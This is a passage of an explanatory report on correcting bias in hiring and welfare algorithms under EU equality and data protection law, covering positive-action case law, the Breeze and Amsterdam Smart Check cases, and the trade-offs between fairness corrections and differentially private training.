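| Fairness constraint | Yes | No | Good, until the company retrains |
| Separate thresholds | Only to set the thresholds | Yes | Poor |

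The recruiter could delete each applicant's answer after the decision, but it would have to ask the next applicant the same question. Because the bias would remain in the model, the company would never stop needing the data. Ethnicity would also help determine who gets an interview, whereas Article 4a allows its use only to detect and correct bias. Other methods of correction expose far less data. A company would therefore struggle to show that separate thresholds by ethnicity are strictly necessary. For sex and age, which are not sensitive data, the main obstacle is equality law.

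### Whether separate thresholds are direct discrimination

Under the thresholds above, an applicant with 58 points gets an interview if she belongs to the minority but is rejected if she belongs to the majority. The company treats the rejected applicant less favourably because of her ethnic origin, which is direct discrimination even if its intentions are good.

The company might reply that this is positive action, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. The equality directives permit member states to maintain or adopt such measures but do not require them to. Weerts and colleagues note that only some national laws extend positive action to private companies, so an employer first has to check whether its country's law allows it.

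The CJEU has set narrow limits. In *Kalanke* (European Court of Justice, 1995), the Court considered a Bremen law that gave women priority over equally qualified men for public-sector jobs in sectors where women were under-represented. The city had relied on this law to choose Heike Glissmann over Eckhard Kalanke for a post as section manager. The Court held that a rule giving women "absolute and unconditional priority" goes beyond promoting equal opportunities and replaces equal opportunity with equal representation.

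Two years later, the Court accepted a similar rule. Hellmut Marschall had applied for a promotion in North Rhine-Westphalia, and the authority told him that it had to promote an equally qualified woman because fewer women than men held posts in that pay bracket (European Court of Justice, 1997). The important difference was that this law made an exception if reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance in his favour. The Court allowed priority for equally qualified women under certain conditions, including an objective assessment of every candidate that could override the priority (Eurofound, *ECJ rules that law on priority for women in promotions conforms with*, 1997).

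In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court rejected a university policy that let a sufficiently qualified woman win a post over a better-qualified man. It was more lenient in *Badeck* (2000), accepting a minimum share of women tied to their share among graduates and students in each discipline, but it again ruled out automatic preference.

Ordinary group thresholds fail these tests because they apply automatically and select people with lower scores over those with higher scores. Weerts and colleagues think a narrower version might pass. The company would treat scores within a small range as equal and prefer the under-represented group only within that range. A person would have to review each case and be able to reach a different result. This would also require evidence that applicants at opposite ends of the range are equally suitable, because the gap between a model's scores of 58 and 60 may be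 a real difference or noise.

Even this version is uncertain for ethnicity, because the Court's case law on positive action has mainly concerned sex. The scope of a measure also matters, as a Dutch example shows. Eindhoven University of Technology reserved all its academic vacancies for women for a limited period from 2019. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a state-funded body that assesses discrimination cases, found the programme too broad. It approved a version limited to disciplines with fewer than 35% women, according to *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025).

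### Favouring a group or removing an error

Weerts and colleagues argue that many corrections do not need to be justified as positive action. Treating every correction as a preference assumes that the uncorrected scores are neutral. If managers rejected capable minority applicants out of prejudice, "not hired" is a faulty measure of ability. Correcting that measure removes an unfair advantage from majority applicants without giving minority applicants a new one. The same applies to correcting a model that predicts less accurately for one group.

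This distinction seems right, but a company needs evidence to rely on it. The recruiter cannot tell from the hiring records whether minority applicants received fewer approvals because managers were prejudiced, because fewer of them had the required skills, or both. Equalising selection rates assumes that prejudice explains the whole gap. The recruiter could ask trained assessors to judge a random sample of old applications without names or other signs of origin. If they rated minority applicants higher than the managers had, the recruiter would know roughly how large the error was and could replace the managers' labels with better ones.

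Weerts and colleagues expect that directly adjusting scores by group would breach the principle of equal treatment in almost every case, even if it makes the scores more accurate. For example, a company might find that managers undervalued minority applicants by five points on average, and add five points to every minority applicant's score. Some of those applicants were assessed fairly and would now gain an advantage.

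The CJEU's judgment in *Test-Achats* (2011) supports them. Insurers had charged men and women different premiums because sex is statistically related to life expectancy and driving behaviour. The court held that using sex in this way was incompatible with equal treatment, and struck down the exception in EU law that had allowed it indefinitely. An accurate group average is therefore a weak justification for treating a member of that group differently. For the same reason, the recruiter would struggle to defend a bonus for ethnicity by showing that it reduces the model's average error.

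The ruling leaves more room for using a protected characteristic in training. Weerts and colleagues cite the American legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that a model may use group membership during training if it doesn't use it to make decisions. They add that even using it to make decisions may be lawful if nobody is worse off. For example, heart disease can cause different symptoms in women and men, so a diagnostic model that uses a patient's sex may be more accurate for both. This is seldom possible in hiring, because when a company has a fixed number of interviews, an applicant who gains one takes it from someone else.

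### The Breeze ruling

In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had to decide whether correcting a suspected bias in the dating app Breeze would count as preferential treatment. Breeze has about 30,000 active users a month and shows each user only a few profiles a day, which its algorithm selects for a high predicted chance of a match. The algorithm had no data on ethnicity and no access to photographs, but some users complained that they saw too little ethnic diversity. Breeze suspected that the algorithm showed dark-skinned users and users of non-Dutch origin less often, and asked the Institute whether it could intervene.

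The algorithm was suspected of exaggerating its users' preferences. If people like one profile 30% of the time and another 20% of the time, an algorithm that always chooses the likelier match will show the first profile every time and never show the second. The Institute accepted that users may have ethnic preferences in dating, but held that Breeze may not amplify them.

It concluded that the algorithm discriminated indirectly, and that Breeze was both allowed and obliged to correct this because it had offered no justification. Raising the disadvantaged users' chances of a match for this purpose was not positive discrimination, since it would make their position more equal rather than privileged.

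The ruling supports the argument of Weerts and colleagues, who welcomed it, but it does not settle the question for the recruiter. The Institute's decisions are advisory. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the Institute accepted Breeze's account without statistical proof and did not examine whether the company could have justified the effect. The Institute also did not say how Breeze should measure equal treatment or which technique to use. Showing a profile more often is a milder intervention than giving one applicant an interview instead of another, so the ruling only weakly supports separate thresholds in hiring.

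Breeze could remove much of the suspected bias without knowing anyone's ethnicity. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest limiting how far popular profiles crowd out others, for instance by making every recommendation mutual, so that two users are always shown to each other. If every active user also gets a set number of recommendations, each profile will appear a minimum number of times. Nobody has yet shown how well this works for less popular users. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius also suggest changes outside the algorithm. Breeze used to arrange dates only in bars, which may have deterred some Muslims, and has since let users choose other places. In the 2024 PyData Amsterdam talk *Algorithmic bias is everywhere (especially at Breeze)*, the company described its attempts to audit the system without breaking privacy law.

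The Institute took the same approach to job advertisements in February 2025. It found that Facebook had shown advertisements for typically female professions mainly to women, and that its owner, Meta, should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*).

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

A correction can be lawful in form and still fail. The city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them. It expected to save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes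 Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits. The city left out sex, age and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. This sample was unusual because more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the actual population. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement.

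To test the first model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* published the results by nationality:

| Result of the first model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
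| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

By the last measure, the model was biased against Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

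The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among cases labelled as worthy of investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among the remaining cases, it did the reverse. The new model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

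Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened the gap in the last measure in the table and a gap the city had not examined, between parents and people without children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that the model might treat migrant women unfairly even if it was balanced for migrants as a whole. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had asked the city to stop the experiment in March 2022.

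The city ran a live pilot in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the city's own Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

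Nobody has established why. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the many investigations but not the reversal. Chance may have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men and 17% of the women, the difference would be only about 1.7 standard errors. At 30% and 37%, it would be about 3 standard errors and much harder to attribute to chance. The published ratio of 22% alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. The new applicants may also have differed from those in the training data, so that weights suited to one population overcorrected in the other.

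In November 2023, the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but conceded that the city could not be certain it wasn't discriminating. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Stopping was a sound decision because the city had no good evidence that the model was better than its caseworkers, and mistakes would have affected people who depend on welfare. But the applicants returned to a process that the city itself had found to be biased. The Pulitzer Center quotes Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calling this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times.

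The city did not need an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR because it reweighted only by nationality, which is not in itself sensitive data. It also avoided the main legal objection to separate thresholds because it did not use nationality to decide individual cases. These choices did not make the correction reliable. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as treating groups more equally than caseworkers on almost all sensitive characteristics, which was true of the tests before the pilot. A provider that documents only tests of this kind may present a correction as successful after it has failed in use.

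### Levelling down

The recruiter could close its 15-point gap by rejecting 120 more majority applicants, which would lower their selection rate to 35%. No minority applicant would be better off. This is called levelling down, and a fairness constraint can cause it unnoticed because the formula measures only the difference between groups. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) warns that developers can equalise error rates by making more mistakes about the group that was doing better.

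The risk is smaller when the number of places is fixed, because each interview one applicant loses goes to another. It is greater for loans, medical diagnoses or face recognition, where a system can work worse for everyone.

EU equality law sometimes lets lawmakers level down by withdrawing an advantage for the future, but it does not treat this as a remedy for people who have already suffered discrimination. A court can extend the advantage to them instead. In *Cresco Investigation* (2019), an Austrian law gave a paid Good Friday holiday only to members of certain churches. The CJEU held that until Austria restored equal treatment, employers had to give other employees the same benefit on request. Austria then abolished the special holiday for everyone.

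A company that levels down its model takes further risks. If it rejects the 120 additional people because they belong to the majority, they can claim direct discrimination. Rejecting capable people without helping anyone is also hard to reconcile with the GDPR's fairness principle, which covers unjustifiable harm to any person. And a less accurate model is harder to justify as a means of finding good employees. The company should therefore record each group's results before and after a correction, as well as the gap between the groups.

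### How well the corrections work

Researchers have proposed hundreds of correction methods, but practitioners seem to rarely use them. Between July and September 2025, Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals, mainly about the Dutch public and semi-public sector. None reported using such methods, and several were reluctant to. The sample is small and offers little evidence about private employers, but the interviewees' work included the responsible use of algorithms.

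Weerts considers the methods mostly ineffective because they treat a gap as an optimisation problem and ignore its cause. If a model makes more errors about applicants with foreign degrees because its training data included few of them, a penalty during training cannot supply the missing information. If the labels reflect prejudice, equalising error rates may help the wrong people.

The obvious way to correct bias in a language model is to instruct it not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks compared such instructions with a change inside the model. They asked commercial and open models to assess job applicants. Instructions that had worked in simple tests failed when the tests included realistic details, such as a company description or an order to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates then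 differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates.

Their alternative finds the patterns in the model's internal calculations that correspond to race and sex, and neutralises them while the model processes an application. This reduced the differences to below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%, with little loss of performance. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the bias may differ in current ones.

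This method has a legal advantage over separate thresholds because it applies the same procedure to every application and does not require a company to know any real applicant's ethnicity, since Karvonen and Marks found the patterns with artificial examples. However, the company needs access to the model's internals, which it has with an open model but usually not with one it rents. The method also would not help if the model undervalues foreign degrees for reasons unrelated to race.

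### Better data, a different target, or no model

The cause of a gap should determine the remedy. For inaccurate predictions about a small group, Weerts recommends collecting more records or adding variables that are informative about that group. The recruiter could ask experts to compare foreign degrees with domestic ones, so that their value no longer has to be estimated from a few past decisions. Developers can also compare several models, since some are often about equally accurate overall but differ in how they treat particular groups. The company can then choose the one with the smallest gap without giving anyone a bonus.

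If the labels are faulty, the company should change what the model predicts. Weerts gives the example of a healthcare system that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they needed. People with poor access to care cost less even when they are just as ill, so direct measures of health would be a better target. The recruiter could replace "hired" with the results of a work test that assessors mark without knowing who took it. It would need to give the test to some applicants chosen at random, because testing only people the old model ranked highly would reproduce part of its bias.

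The company can drop the criterion that causes the difference from a simple points formula, but in a complex model other proxies usually take its place. Weerts concludes that if the difference in such cases has no justification, the only algorithmic alternative may be a new model with a new target.

These options also matter if the recruiter has to justify its model in court. Weerts notes that a less harmful alternative can be reasonable even if it costs slightly more or works slightly less well. A company that tried only a fairness constraint, and never asked whether "hired" was the right thing to predict, would have a weak justification.

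Sometimes the cause of bias lies outside the model. One of Weerts's interviewees explained that an authority may select some groups for checks more often because their members don't know about a payment duty or submit incomplete information. Clearer information could then prevent the errors without any change to the algorithm.

The recruiter should not use the model if it cannot explain the gap, has no better target, and sees the bias return in new data. It should then compare the model with its replacement. If the replacement is the same managers whose decisions caused the model's bias, dropping the model will not protect minority applicants unless the company also changes how those managers choose.

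## How training with privacy guarantees affects minority groups

Deleting applicants' answers about their ethnicity may not remove every trace of them. If the recruiter used the answers to correct its model, the model may have memorised some of them, along with details from the old applications. Memorising means storing features of particular training records as well as general patterns. A language model may repeat a sentence from someone's CV. A ranking model does not produce text, but its predictions may be unusually confident for people whose records it was trained on. Someone who knows a woman's details could use this to work out that she once applied to the company, which she may not want her present employer to know.

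Training with differential privacy limits such leaks, but it can make a model less accurate for small groups. Correcting bias can weaken privacy by making members of small groups easier to recognise in the training data.

### When the law pushes towards private training

According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the risk of someone extracting personal data from the model itself and the risk of someone obtaining such data by querying it are both insignificant for every person in the training data. The assessment must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. As with anonymised records, a low average risk is not enough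 if the risk to a few people remains significant.

If a model is not anonymous, the GDPR applies to it as well as to the training data. A recruiter that keeps its model on its own servers can accept this, because it has to comply with the GDPR anyway. The problem is bigger for a vendor that sends copies to hundreds of employers. If the vendor used ethnicity data to correct the model and the model memorised that data, supplying copies could give other parties access to sensitive data, which point (d) of Article 4a of the AI Act forbids. Keeping the model could also conflict with the duty to delete the data in point (e). Article 4a does not mention trained models, but a careful vendor would rule out these problems before release.

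Articles 25 and 32 of the GDPR apply even if nobody claims that the model is anonymous. Article 25 requires data protection by design, and Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. Both give pseudonymisation as an example, and Article 32 adds encryption, but neither mentions differential privacy. The EDPB lists differential privacy among the techniques that can support a claim of anonymity, along with removing unnecessary personal data before training and using methods that reduce memorisation. The EDPB also accepts that a model open only to employees may need less testing than a public one. The case for private training is thus strongest when a vendor distributes a model trained on sensitive data.

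### How private training works

Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent. They repeatedly calculate how to change the parameters to reduce the model's errors, and make a small change in that direction. The private version, known as DP-SGD, limits and blurs each person's effect on these changes. With the recruiter's 28,000 training records, it would work as follows:

1. The program picks a random batch of, say, 256 records.
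2. For each record, it calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change the parameters to reduce the error on that record. The larger the error, the longer the gradient tends to be.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length exceeds a limit S, the program shrinks it to S and keeps its direction.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the total.
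5. It divides the result by 256 and changes the parameters slightly in that direction.
6. It adds the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and training stops before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

In symbols, with g for one record's gradient and ‖g‖ for its length:

change in parameters ∝ (sum of g × min(1, S/‖g‖) + noise)/256

Clipping limits each record's contribution to at most S, so the developer knows how much noise is enough to hide one person. Besides the ε defined earlier, the guarantee has a second parameter, δ, a small amount by which probabilities may exceed the e^ε limit. Developers usually set δ below one divided by the number of records.

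Both clipping and noise can harm small groups more than large ones. Suppose that the clipping threshold S is 1 and the model already predicts well for applicants with domestic degrees. Their gradients have a length of about 0.5, so clipping leaves them unchanged. The model still makes large errors for applicants with foreign degrees, whose gradients have a length of 12. Clipping removes eleven-twelfths of their influence, so the model is slower to correct these errors.

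If 2% of the records come from people with foreign degrees, a batch of 256 contains about five of their records. Even if all five gradients point in the same direction, they can push the parameters by at most 5 units, while the other 251 records can push by up to 251. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in both directions, so it hardly affects the larger push but can distort the smaller one considerably.

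### The experiments of 2019

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, demonstrated this effect with handwritten digits. They cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. An ordinary model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. A model trained privately at ε = 6.23 recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s.

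Clipping or noise alone reduced accuracy on the 8s only to 93%. With noise alone, the unclipped gradients of the 8s were large enough to outweigh the noise. With clipping alone, the model still learned slowly from the 8s. With both, the clipped gradients were too weak to overcome the noise. Training for longer did not close the gap, and larger batches narrowed it but raised ε. The loss occurred even though ε = 6.23 is a weak guarantee, which allows one person's data to make a result about 500 times as likely.

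Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar effects in data about people. They trained a model to classify gender from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned ones, and private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. A model that classified tweets as positive or negative lost more accuracy on African-American English, which accounted for 1,000 of the 61,000 tweets. Group size was not the only factor, because a private model trained on photographs of plants and animals recognised reptiles well even though they were relatively rare. A small group whose members resemble everyone else in the relevant respects may therefore lose less accuracy than a larger group with more varied data.

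### Whether tuning removes the gap

In 2023 de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that private training need not put minorities at an extra disadvantage if developers tune the settings they choose before training, such as the size of each step, the number of passes through the data and the clipping limit. Early studies often reused settings that suited an ordinary model, so the 2019 results do not show that private training always harms minorities.

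Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested this suggestion on six data sets at ε = 5. Without new settings, private training reduced overall accuracy on all six and significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. They then tried up to 384 combinations of settings per data set and chose the most accurate:

| Data set | What the model predicts | Groups compared | Effect of tuning on the accuracy gap |
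|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | Whether a defendant is re-arrested | Women and men | Removed the harm from private training |
| Adult | Whether income exceeds $50,000 | Women and men | Narrowed the gap |
| CelebA | Gender from a photograph | People with and without glasses | No significant improvement |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | The digits 2 and 8 | No significant improvement |

Tuning is therefore worth trying but unreliable. The result also depends on the fairness metric. In an employment data set, Demelius and colleagues compared people with and without difficulty seeing. Private training did not significantly widen the accuracy gap, but it widened the gaps in selection rates and error rates, and tuning improved neither. A hiring company that checked only accuracy would miss this disadvantage for disabled people.

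Tuning also adds to the privacy loss, because each training run uses the same records and the choice of the best run can reveal something about them. The ε for the final run alone therefore understates the total. Demelius and colleagues cite experiments in which this extra leakage was very small, but methods for including it in the formal guarantee are still immature. They also tested a variant of private training that scales all gradients by the same factor, which preserves the direction of their average. This variant often helped and seldom did harm, but it did not reliably make the model fairer.

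Developers can also pretrain a model on public data, so that it has less to learn from the private records. This could reduce the gap, because a model that already handles varied inputs makes fewer large errors on small groups. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used face and species models pretrained on public images, and the unequal losses still occurred. They did not compare these models with ones trained from scratch, so pretraining may have made the gap smaller without removing it.

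### When a private model only looks fair

Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, divided people by outcome as well as by protected characteristic, and found losses that a comparison of whole groups could hide. In marketing data from a bank, most customers had the unfavourable outcome. When the researchers replaced a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, with a private version, accuracy changed as follows:

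| Customers | Favourable outcome | Unfavourable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | Down 55 points, to below 5% | Up 14 points |
| 25 and over | Down 43 points, to below 5% | Up 3 points |

The private model evidently predicted the common, unfavourable outcome for almost everyone, so it became nearly equally useless for younger and older customers with the favourable outcome. A private hiring model that rejected almost all qualified applicants would likewise have a tiny gap in true positive rates between groups. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that fairness metrics often improved under differential privacy only because the model had become worse for everyone, a form of levelling down.

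These losses may be larger than necessary, because the researchers kept the settings they had used for the ordinary models. The results still show that people with a rare outcome can lose the most accuracy, even if they belong to the majority rather than a protected minority. In the Compas data, one under-represented subgroup consisted of white defendants with the outcome that the researchers classed as favourable. At ε = 3 and ε = 5, accuracy for this subgroup fell by up to 49 points, and in nine of ten tests an attacker could still recognise its members in the training data more often than the researchers' target allowed.

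### Why perfect fairness and pure privacy exclude each other

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* that differential privacy can rule out exactly equal error rates, even if the developer knows the whole population. This conflict follows from the definitions, so better settings cannot remove it. In its usual form, the result is that no training method can satisfy pure differential privacy (where δ is zero), guarantee equal true positive rates and be more accurate than a model that gives everyone the same answer.

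Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in the original proof. The population that was supposed to make the model unfair in fact had equal true positive rates. Agarwal then proved a stronger result with a short argument, which the recruiter's model can illustrate:

1. Suppose that training on the company's real data has some chance, however small, of producing a model that selects only people with domestic degrees.
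2. Change one applicant's record. Under pure differential privacy, the chance of getting the same model can shrink by at most a factor of e^ε, so it cannot become zero.
3. Change the other records one by one. The chance may become tiny, but it stays above zero for every possible data set.
4. Now choose a data set in which every minority applicant is qualified and has a foreign degree, and every majority applicant is qualified and has a domestic one. The model's true positive rate is 0% for the minority and 100% for the majority.
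5. The training method therefore has some chance of producing an unfair model, so it cannot guarantee fairness.

The same argument applies to any model that selects some people and rejects others. Such a model always treats some member of one group differently from some member of the other, and a population could consist only of people like these two. So only a model that selects everyone or nobody is fair for every population.

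Allowing a small gap between groups does not avoid the problem. If the company tolerates a gap of five points, the imagined population still produces one of 100. But the argument fails if δ is above zero, because a small enough chance of getting a particular model may then drop to zero. It also fails if the company accepts a method with a tiny chance of producing an unfair model. Cummings and colleagues also describe an efficient method that is private, useful and approximately fair with high probability.

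The theorem has little practical effect on the recruiter. It holds for any finite ε, even one too large to give much protection, so it does not measure how much accuracy a minority loses at ε = 1 or ε = 5. DP-SGD uses a δ above zero, and the AI Act does not demand exactly equal rates. A vendor should still distrust any product that promises both perfect fairness and pure differential privacy.

### Protecting only the sensitive attribute

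The recruiter may need less protection than DP-SGD offers, because it already holds the CVs lawfully and may mainly want to prevent anyone from learning applicants' ethnicity from the corrected model. In *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018) designed two algorithms for cases where the law restricts collecting the sensitive attribute. Both combine differential privacy with equalised odds, meaning equal error rates. One adjusts a finished model's decisions and the other changes the training. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) explains that these algorithms are consistent with the theorem because they allow δ to be above zero.

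In this approach, two data sets count as neighbours if they differ only in one person's sensitive attribute. The algorithm therefore needs to hide each applicant's ethnicity, but not their CV or the fact that they applied. It can learn from the CVs without noise and add noise only where it uses ethnicity.

For example, the recruiter's model selected 63 of 90 qualified minority applicants, a true positive rate of 70%. At ε = 1, adding noise to these counts would change the measured rate by about 2.4 percentage points, half the sampling error of 4.8 points. The company could base a correction on the noisy figures and lose little precision.

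Privacy noise has a larger effect on smaller groups and when the algorithm uses the sensitive attribute repeatedly during training. Chang and Shokri (2020) note in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* that accuracy drops significantly under the algorithms of Jagielski and colleagues. The method that adjusts a trained model's decisions by group also raises the legal problem of using separate thresholds for different groups.

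Protecting only the attribute fits the privacy measures that Article 4a requires for ethnicity data. But it does not make a model anonymous, because the model may still reveal that someone applied or what her CV contained, including a position at a mosque. An outsider can still guess ethnicity from a surname.

### How fairness constraints can expose small groups

Chang and Shokri studied the reverse effect, in which a fairness correction weakens privacy. They measured it with membership inference, an attack that tries to infer whether a person's record was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on, so the attacker guesses "member" when the error falls below a threshold. Random guessing is right half the time.

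The researchers created 2,500 artificial records and trained neural networks on half of them. The smallest subgroup, people from the minority with an unfavourable outcome, made up about 2% of the records, or roughly 25 people in the training data. The attack was correct for 61.8% of this subgroup when the model had no fairness constraint, and for 69.2% when it had one. For the other subgroups, the attack's success rate changed by less than one percentage point.

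The model's accuracy explains the increase. In one comparison, the constraint raised accuracy for the small subgroup from 48% to 81% on training records, but only from 42% to 54% on new ones. The model had met the constraint largely by memorising the subgroup's few training records. In the recruiter's case, minority applicants in the old files would lose privacy, while new minority applicants would gain little.

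Real data gave a similar result. In a law school data set, the most affected subgroup made up 2.7% of the records. With decision trees up to ten levels deep, a fairness constraint raised the attack's success on this subgroup from 71% to 82%. With trees of five levels, it rose only from 56% to 58%, because the simpler model could not memorise as much. The attack used thresholds chosen with knowledge of the training data, so a real attacker would probably do worse.

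Adjusting the finished model's decisions reduced the risk instead. In the artificial data, the attack's success on the smallest subgroup fell from 64% to 55%. But this method equalised error rates by cutting accuracy for the corresponding majority subgroup from 86% to 48%, so the privacy gain came from levelling down.

Newer work by Suleymanov and colleagues partly contradicts the earlier conclusion that making models fairer weakens privacy. They tested five fairness methods with three attacks on ten versions of six real data sets and on artificial data. A fairness constraint similar to the one in the 2020 study generally reduced the privacy risk for random forests, but performed poorly on single decision trees and neural networks. Reweighting usually reduced the risk slightly. Overall accuracy changed by no more than about three points, but accuracy for individual subgroups changed by up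 to 33 points.

The smallest subgroups remained the most exposed whichever method the researchers used. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this with an approximation in which one record's influence on the model is inversely proportional to the size of its subgroup. A record in a subgroup of 25 people would then have 40 times as much influence as one in a subgroup of 1,000. Adding records of new people from a small group, rather than copies of existing records, can therefore improve both fairness and privacy. This makes collecting better data a safer correction than a strict constraint on a complex model, although the company then holds data on more people.

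### What a provider should test and document

A vendor that wants its hiring model to be both fair and private should compare four versions: an ordinary model, one with the bias correction, one with private training, and one with both. It should tune each version separately, then record each group's selection rate, true and false positive rates, and how well membership inference works against it. It should also divide groups by outcome, since the worst results in these studies were often for people with a rare outcome.

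These tests require data on each person's group, so the vendor has to run them before it deletes the ethnicity data under Article 4a. The results are again uncertain for small groups. If the vendor tests an attack on 25 people from the training data and 25 others, the standard error of the attack's accuracy is about seven percentage points, as large as the increase that Chang and Shokri found in their artificial data. They averaged 30 runs, and a vendor can likewise repeat the training with different random splits of its data and average the results.

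The EDPB suggests testing against other attacks too, including attempts to infer a person's attributes or reconstruct training records. It warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. If an authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the anonymisation measures were effective, it may find that the controller has breached the accountability principle.

Besides the impact assessment and any advice from the data protection officer, the vendor's file should contain:

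- who might attack the model, and whether they would have a copy of it or only its answers
- ε, δ and the clipping limit, and whether the guarantee covers a person's whole record or only the sensitive attribute
- how many training runs the tuning took, and whether ε includes them
- the results of every attack and accuracy test for each group, with their uncertainty
- the reasons for choosing the released version over the others.

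The last item matters most when the two aims conflict. Suppose private training cuts the true positive rate for minority applicants from 70% to 50%, and the majority's from 72% to 70%. A low ε would not justify releasing that model for hiring. The vendor could look for more minority records, use a simpler model or accept a higher ε. It could also keep an ordinary model on its own servers and give employers only a ranked list, without exact scores. Outsiders would then not see the detailed output that the attacks in these studies used, but the vendor would still have to treat the model as personal data.
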